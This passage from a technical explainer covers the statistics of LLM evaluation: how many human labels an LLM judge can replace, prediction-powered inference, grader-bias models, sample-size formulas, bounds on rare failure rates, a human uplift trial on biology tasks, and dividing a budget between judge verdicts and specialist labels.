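The limit doesn't apply when the invented judge marks a model with an accuracy of 60%, because 82% of its verdicts are right, but the judge still multiplies the value of the labels by only 1.63. The same judge becomes less useful as the models it marks improve. If it marked a model with an accuracy of 90%, 88% of its verdicts would be right, but ρ² would fall to 0.24 and 200 labels would be worth only 264.

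A judge that usually agrees with the reference labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time and its pass rate is unbiased, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so a team using the judge would need as many labels as it would without the judge.

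Dorner and colleagues measured how many reference labels judges save on two benchmarks. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with answers from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B, and used the correlation with the real key to calculate the largest possible saving. The multiplier stayed below two, and often well below, except when the strongest judges marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's preferences replaced those of experts, the multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it.

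A judge can save more reference labels if it reports probabilities instead of pass or fail. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the savings rose for every model. The multiplier slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The experiments use models from 2023 and 2024, but the proof depends on whether marking an answer is as hard as producing one, not on the generation of models. Marking is easier for many tasks, for example when the rubric includes a reference solution or when a leading model marks the work of a small, cheap one. In those cases a judge can save more than half the labels. The limit is most restrictive for a new model that may be better than every available judge, and human labels are also most expensive for such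 a model.

Arawjo turned similar calculations into rules of thumb. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 was about as good as having 1.5 times as many labels, and a ρ² of 0.6 was about as good as having 2.3 times as many. Below 0.2, the gain could almost disappear, and Arawjo advises discarding the judge's scores. For pass/fail verdicts, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond roughly to Cohen's kappas of 0.6 and 0.43. Arawjo recommends correcting the judge's scores however high the agreement is, so kappa is more useful for predicting whether a judge will reduce the number of labels needed than for deciding whether to correct its scores.

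### Collecting labels that can correct a judge

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose the specialists instead choose which answers to mark, and prefer short, clear ones. On those answers, the hypothetical judge's pass rate is only 2 points too high, so the team subtracts 2 points from 66% instead of 6 and reports 64% instead of 60%. More labels of the same kind would narrow the interval around 64% without moving it towards 60%. This is the selection error that Meng described in surveys, but it now affects the labels instead of the main data.

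Arawjo advises drawing the sample separately for each model or condition. If the analysis compares two models question by question, the specialists should label both models' answers to each sampled question. Arawjo found that these paired comparisons suffer least when random sampling is impossible, but the team should still disclose how it chose which answers to label.

The labels must also be separate from any data the team used to improve the judge. If a team reads the judge's mistakes on 200 labelled answers and rewrites the prompt to avoid them, the judge will be more accurate on those 200 than on other answers. If it then scores the labelled answers 1 point too high and the rest 4 points too high, the corrected score will be about 3 points too high. The team can avoid this by setting aside some labels for the correction before anyone looks at them.

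The correction removes the judge's bias, but any bias in the reference labels carries over in full to the corrected score. In a random sample, p̂ − p̂_L averages zero, so the corrected score averages h, the pass rate the same specialists would have given to all the answers. If they pass 64% of answers when only 60% are correct, perhaps because their rubric omits a vital warning, the corrected score will settle at 64%, however many answers they label.

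Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. The software library that accompanies the paper reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, because the statistical approximations become unreliable and the correction can do worse than the human labels alone. Arawjo describes the cutoff of 15 as only loosely based on the simulations. Both figures are minimums for a trustworthy interval, which may still be too wide to be useful. With the invented judge, 30 labels give an interval of about ±14 points.

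With only 30 labelled answers, the judge may also match the specialists on every one. Prediction-powered inference then treats the judge as perfect and adds no uncertainty for its errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to each condition's labels, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly rejects. These leave the estimated bias at zero but widen the interval.

The corrections work well in simulations when the labeled items are chosen at random. Arawjo applied prediction-powered inference to nine common significance tests and ran about 3.7 million simulated comparisons between equally good groups, with judges of varying noise and bias. The corrected tests had a false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

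### Modelling the graders directly

Another approach is to fit a statistical model to the scores that includes the graders' habits. Researchers in educational testing have long done this with the many-facet Rasch model. For grader g scoring model i's answer to question j, it sets the log-odds of a score of k instead of k − 1 to

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = a_i − d_j − b_g − t_k

where a_i is the model's ability, d_j is the question's difficulty, b_g is the grader's severity and t_k reflects how hard it is to reach score k. If a strict grader happened to mark most of one model's answers, the fitted abilities allow for that, as long as there is enough overlap between graders.

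For judgements that pick the better of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model does a similar job. It sets the log-odds that answer A beats answer B to the difference in the two models' abilities, and analysts can add terms for bias:

log[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = a_A − a_B + c × (position) + d × (difference in length)

Katoch and colleagues estimated position and length bias with a model of this kind. *Skewed Score*, by Dubois and colleagues, describes a general version that covers both ratings and pairwise choices and gives an interval for each effect. It also places graders in groups, such as people and LLM judges, so that estimates for graders with few scores can draw on data from the rest of their group.

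These models can show why graders disagree. In one simulated example from *Skewed Score*, a standard measure of agreement between human and LLM graders was below zero, which normally suggests that the scores are useless. The fitted model showed that the human graders gave consistently higher scores than the LLM graders. Agreement rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity, so most of the disagreement came from this consistent difference. A team could fix that by adjusting the scores, whereas random disagreement would call for more ratings.

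Without reference labels, the statistical models can estimate only differences in severity between graders. In the Rasch formula, adding one unit to every grader's severity and one unit to every AI model's ability leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Harsh graders marking excellent answers would therefore produce the same scores as lenient graders marking mediocre ones. Analysts get round this by convention, usually by setting the average severity to zero.

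Suppose three LLM judges give the same answers average scores of 70, 66 and 62 out of 100, and the correct average is 60. The fitted model will correctly estimate that the first judge is 4 points more lenient than average and the third is 4 points more severe. But the adjusted score will be 66, which is still 6 points too high, because the adjustment doesn't remove the leniency that all three judges share.

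The same problem affects the other bias terms. If one judge's scores rise faster with length than another's, the statistical model can estimate the difference. But if all the judges give longer answers higher scores, it can't separate bias from a real difference in quality. Two judges that each favour their own developer's AI model will disagree in a detectable way, but a preference that all the judges share for one AI model looks the same as higher quality.

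Human scores in the data can settle these questions if analysts treat them as the standard. Dubois and colleagues do this, describing human scores as "a form of ground truth". The model then estimates how far the LLM judges differ from people, with an interval that depends on the number of human scores, but it doesn't detect any bias that the people share. Modelling the graders can make good use of reference labels, especially when several graders mark overlapping sets of answers, but it doesn't replace those labels.

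Researchers can measure some biases without human labels because they know how two scores should relate. For example, reformatting an answer shouldn't change its score for correctness, so any change reveals an error. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much a judge's scores move when the answers are reformatted, then shrink the scores towards a central value and add random noise. They choose the amounts of shrinkage and noise to guarantee that a further change of the same kind will rarely move the scores by more than a set tolerance. On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, the adjusted scores of four judges kept correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

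The guarantee limits how much a judge's scores respond to the changes the researchers test. Feuer and colleagues define the ideal judgement as the one the same judge would have given without the unwanted influence, and they say it is "not necessarily correct". If the invented judge passed the same 30% of incorrect answers in every format, its scores wouldn't change in such a test, and the model would still appear to be 66% accurate.

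## How many questions, graders, participants and reference labels are needed

The number of observations an evaluation needs depends on what the team wants to claim. Estimating one model's pass rate usually takes fewer questions than showing that one model beats another by a few points. Showing that a judge is unbiased requires reference labels. Every sample-size formula also needs inputs that the team has to estimate in advance, and a poor estimate can leave a study far too small.

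### One pass rate

To report a pass rate p to within w on either side, with 95% confidence, a team needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

independent questions. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a team with no idea of the result can use 0.25. For a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 questions. A team that expects a pass rate near 90% needs only about 385. A margin of 1 point takes about 9,600 in the worst case.

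The team would need more questions if some of them were related. If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the variance would be 3.7 times as large, and the team would need nearly 4,000 questions instead of 1,070.

The margin does not cover the grader's own errors, such as the invented judge's 6-point bias.

### A difference between two models

Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a stated size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repetitions to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Miller turns this into a formula for two models that answer the same questions:

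n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on a question varies from one attempt to the next, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives to each question. The remaining term is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the models' average scores:

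ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

If the two models find the same questions hard, the covariance is large and ω² is small.

Miller's example sets δ to 3 points and ω² to 1/9. It sets σ_A² and σ_B² to zero because each model is scored by the probability it assigns to the correct option. These values require 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The value of 1/9 looks like a mistake. Miller derives it from variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but those inputs give an ω² of 1/12, which requires only 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9 and therefore 969 questions.

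A more important limit is that most evaluations score written answers, which vary between attempts. If scores are pass-or-fail and chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variances between attempts, σ_A² and σ_B², are each 1/6. The table still uses Miller's ω² of 1/9.

| Answers to each question from each model | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Difference detectable with 198 questions (points) |
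|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,880 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 969 | 6.6 |

The figures of 13.2 and 7.5 are Miller's, and with an ω² of 1/12 they would be 12.9 and 6.8. Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. With 1,980 different questions, each asked once, the team could detect a difference of 4.2 points. Repeated answers are therefore mainly useful when good questions are scarce or expensive to write.

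The variances have to come from pilot results in which models answered each question several times. When questions come in groups, Miller advises drawing whole groups for the pilot to capture the correlation within them. A team that uses an LLM judge should also allow for the judge's errors. The hypothetical judge shrinks the measured differences between models, so a team using it would need up to 2.8 times as many questions.

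Miller's formula covers a single planned comparison, but people use leaderboards to make many. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were no longer significant. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, and a test that paired the models' answers question by question might have found these gaps significant. If a team divides its 5% false-positive rate equally among 36 comparisons, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.20 and the number of questions needed roughly doubles.

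### Sets of fewer than a few hundred questions

Many expert benchmarks are too small for the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent scores follow the bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the examples of MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and AIME, with 15 mathematics problems. With few questions, the bell curve fits poorly. The standard error is also unreliable because it is calculated from the same few scores, so a model that happens to answer everything correctly gets a standard error of zero.

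Bowyer and colleagues simulated test results for 3 to 100 questions, drawing true accuracies evenly from between 0 and 1, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time on average. The binomial formula gives about 94% for a model with a true accuracy of 50% but only 88% for one with a true accuracy of 95%, so these intervals are least reliable for strong models on easy tests.

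The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed scores, performed poorly too. If all 20 answers are correct, every new sample will be all correct as well. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

For pass-or-fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy p that would put the observed score p̂ within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies:

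|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers out of 20 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 12 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |

The simplest Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test, and its lower end for 20 correct answers is also 84%. Bayesian methods are easier to extend to other problems. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. However, Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail comparisons deteriorates beyond about 125 items, so the choice of method still depends on sample size.

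Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a number of questions above which the usual interval is safe. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and does no worse on large sets, so a team can use it at every size. It shows the uncertainty accurately but doesn't reduce it. If a model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, the team still can't tell whether its true accuracy is 40% or 75%.

### Labels to detect a grader's bias

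To test a judge for bias, a team needs answers that both the judge and a specialist have marked. Let d be the judge's verdict minus the specialist's, so that it is 1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong rejection and 0 when the two agree. For 80% power to detect an average difference of b, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / b²

For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the hypothetical judge wrongly passes 12% of all answers and wrongly rejects 6%. The mean of d is therefore 0.06, and its variance is 0.18 − 0.0036 = 0.1764. The formula gives about 385 doubly marked answers.

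With more than about 62 questions, the judge's bias is larger than the sampling error in its score. But a team that has specialists mark 62 answers has only about a 20% chance of detecting the bias, and marking 200 answers raises the chance to about 52%. A non-significant result from a sample of either size is therefore weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. Reporting how large a bias the data cannot rule out is more informative, as Kaplan does for changes in a model's behaviour. For an unbiased judge that makes the same number of errors, getting an interval of ±3 points around the estimated bias takes about 770 labels.

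The required sample size varies widely between tasks. Kucia and colleagues looked for bias in 200 combinations of model, essay trait, prompt and data set. They found it in 198, using between 5 and 1,460 essays. In the other two, the whole data set was not enough to detect any. A study planned for 80% power needs more essays. For example, it would need about 2,300 to detect that Llama-3.1-70B's overall scores were 0.05 points too low.

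A difference in bias between two models is even harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the judge gave model A a false lead of 4 points, specialists would need to mark about 1,550 answers from each model to detect the difference with 80% power.

A team can correct a bias with prediction-powered inference without first detecting it. The team needs the larger samples if it wants to rely on the judge's uncorrected scores, because it then has to show that the bias is small.

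### When to stop adding questions

If nobody corrects the bias b, extra questions reduce only the standard error. Once the standard error has fallen to a third of the bias, the root mean square error is

√(b² + b²/9) = 1.054b

and unlimited further questions would bring it down only to b, an improvement of about 5%. For a pass rate p, this point comes at

n = 9p(1 − p) / b²

| Plausible bias (points) | Questions at which to stop, for a pass rate of 66% |
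|---|---|
| 1 | 20,200 |
| 2 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 2,240 |
| 6 | 560 |
| 10 | 200 |

For the invented judge, the stopping point is about 560 questions. Under the same rule, a survey can stop at 81 respondents when people's estimates of the time AI saves them have a standard deviation of 30 points and a shared bias of 10 points.

The rule's weak point is that the team has to estimate the bias. It can do so from a small set of reference labels or from published results for similar judges and tasks, but either source will give a range. If the range is 3 to 6 points, the stopping point is 2,240 questions at the low end and 560 at the high end. Using the low end may waste some money on extra questions, but that is usually better than stopping too soon.

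For a comparison between two models, b should be the plausible difference between the biases in their scores, which may be much smaller than either bias. A team may also have good reasons to exceed the limit, such as wanting separate results for each subject.

After a correction with reference labels, the uncertainty from those labels takes the place of the bias. Let R² be the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the specialists', which is 0.385 for the invented judge. With n labels, adding questions beyond

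N = 9n × R² / (1 − R²)

can reduce the standard error by only about 5%. That is 5.6 questions for every label, so a team with 200 labels gains little from more than about 1,130 questions.

### Failures too rare to observe

Safety tests often look for failures that should almost never happen. If a model fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

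(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so a team that wants to allow for an occasional failure needs a longer test.

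The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share t, a clean result limits t × r to 3/n, and the bound on the failure rate becomes

r ≈ 3 / (t × n)

The invented judge rejects 70% of incorrect answers. If it also rejects 70% of unsafe answers, 3,000 clean verdicts show only that the failure rate is below 0.14%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 4,300 clean verdicts. The team also has to know t, the share of failures the judge catches. If the judge caught 14 of 20 known failures, the lower end of the Wilson interval for t is 48%, and using that value would raise the bound to about 6.2/n, where n is the number of clean verdicts. More trials can make up for a judge that misses failures at random, but they don't help detect a type of failure it always misses.

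False alarms, by contrast, inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose a judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of acceptable answers, and the model fails once in 1,000 answers. Among 10,000 answers, the judge flags 10 real failures and about 100 acceptable answers. The raw failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Subtracting the expected false alarms requires a very precise estimate of their rate. To estimate a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the true failure rate, specialists would have to mark about 152,000 acceptable answers.

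Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for certifying that a failure rate R is below a limit α with an imperfect judge. People mark a small random sample, which gives estimates of t and of the false-alarm rate f. The judge then marks a much larger set. A failure rate exactly at the limit would lead the judge to flag a share

α′ = f + (t − f)α

of the answers. The test certifies the model only if the flagged share is below α′ by a margin that allows for chance in the large set and for uncertainty in t and f. Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this test has more power than the human labels alone only if

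(t − f)² > [ α²t(1 − t)/R + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

If the judge catches every failure and the model's failure rate is close to the limit α, the condition simplifies to f < α / (1 + α), so the false-alarm rate f must be lower than the failure rate. With f at 1% and a limit of 0.1%, the left side of the full condition is 0.98 and the right side is about 9.9, so the judge is far too noisy to help.

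Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. In that setting, a judge that raised some false alarms could help, although prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their test. They warn that their approximations may lose accuracy when failures are rare. Rare failures also make the human sample less useful. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 randomly chosen answers would usually contain no failures and so give no estimate of t.

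For rare failures, such a judge works better as a filter. People can read the 110 flagged answers instead of all 10,000 and discard the false alarms, but they won't see the failures the judge missed. The team can estimate t from failures it has provoked on purpose, though those may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Trials with people

In a trial that tests whether AI helps people, the number of participants usually limits what researchers can detect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples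 did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with language models making success more than twice as likely or cutting its likelihood to about a quarter.

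For two separate groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement. With about 76 people per group and a success rate of 6.6% without language models, the trial had 80% power only if language models raised the rate by about 13 points, to about 20%. The researchers calculated that the power was 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, they would have needed about 250 people per group.

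The trial was too small because its planners overestimated how often participants would succeed. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which would have required about 115 per group. The tasks proved much harder than either set of estimates implied. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to get realistic success rates. A planner can also calculate the sample size needed for a success rate well below the expected one.

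Since so few people finished, the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. If the steps were independent and language models made no difference, that group would lead on 21 or more steps in about one in 180,000 trials. But the steps were not independent, because the same people attempted all of them and had to complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. A few unusually able or persistent people in one group could raise its results on many steps.

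The formula for related questions also shows how much information extra steps add. With 77 people, 22 steps and a hypothetical correlation of 0.5 between results from the same person, the 1,694 recorded results carry as much information as about 147 independent ones. Adding more steps could raise that to at most 154, whereas doubling the number of people would double it.

Recording the steps was still worthwhile because, when only about 6% of people succeed, a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish the many who nearly finished from those who never started. Hong and colleagues modeled each person's progress through each task, which avoids counting the steps as separate people. They estimated a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further. This is moderate evidence of an effect on progress, which is a different outcome from completion.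 The group with language models did worse on only one step, the final step of the cloning task.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the division between cheap and expensive scores as a two-stage design. In the first stage an LLM judge scores all N answers, and in the second people score a random n of them. The team first works out n*, the number of human scores it would need without a judge. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to

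1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

This is the same trade-off as in tuned prediction-powered inference, but it lets a team calculate how many human scores it needs for the precision it wants. In Kim's example, where n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, 65 human scores are enough when the judge provides 2,000. Adding more judge scores can't reduce the number of human scores needed below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The hypothetical judge saves fewer labels. To match the precision of 1,070 human labels alone, a team would need about 717 human labels if the judge scored 5,000 answers and 686 if it scored 10,000. The team would need at least 658 however many answers the judge scored.

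To divide a budget, the team also needs prices. Suppose it has $10,000 to estimate the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time. Each question costs $1, including the model's answer, each verdict from an LLM judge costs $0.10, and each reference label from a specialist costs $20. If c_q is the cost of a question with its verdicts and c_L is the cost of a label, the variance is smallest when

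n / N = √[ (1 − R²) × c_q / (R² × c_L) ]

The team could also average the verdicts of three judges. If each has the same error rates as the invented judge and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, similar to that in the panels of LLM judges described earlier, averaging raises R² from 0.385 to 0.51.

| Plan | Questions | Reference labels | Standard error (points) | Root mean square error (points) |
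|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no labels | 9,090 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Three judges, no labels | 7,690 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Specialists mark everything | 476 | 476 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One judge, half the money on labels | 4,545 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One judge, best split | 1,420 | 421 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Three judges, best split | 1,580 | 397 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The two plans without labels have the smallest standard errors and by far the largest total errors. Adding judges doesn't help them, because all three judges have the same bias. The best plan spends about 80% of the money on specialists. Splitting the money equally does worse than not using a judge at all, because it pays for thousands of verdicts that add little when there are only 250 labels to correct them.

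Using judges saves only about a quarter of the money here. To match the last plan without a judge, specialists would have to mark about 640 answers, at a total cost of roughly $13,500. Judges would save less if questions were more expensive. Once a question with one verdict costs more than c_L × R²/(1 − R²), or about $12.50, the formula gives at least as many labels as questions. Specialists should then mark every answer, and the judge is unnecessary.

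Some teams can save a few more labels by having specialists mark a larger share of the answers on which the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, there are 500 answers of each of two types, and R² is 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. The smallest sample that matches 200 human scores has people mark 94 answers, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. A uniform sample would need about 101. The largest saving in Kim's calculations was 12.9%, and with R² values of 0.6 and 0.3 the saving was just over 2%.

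All these plans depend on an estimate of R², usually from a small pilot. A team that has 2,000 judged answers and wants the equivalent of 200 human scores will collect 85 labels if its pilot estimate is 0.6. If the true value is 0.385, it will get the equivalent of only about 135 scores. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of R².

The calculation also assumes that the specialists' verdicts are correct. If their pass rate is 2 points too high, the root mean square error of the best plan rises from 1.9 to 2.8 points. Doubling the budget to $20,000 would then reduce the error only to 2.4 points, so some of the extra money would probably be better spent on improving the rubric or having a second specialist check doubtful answers.
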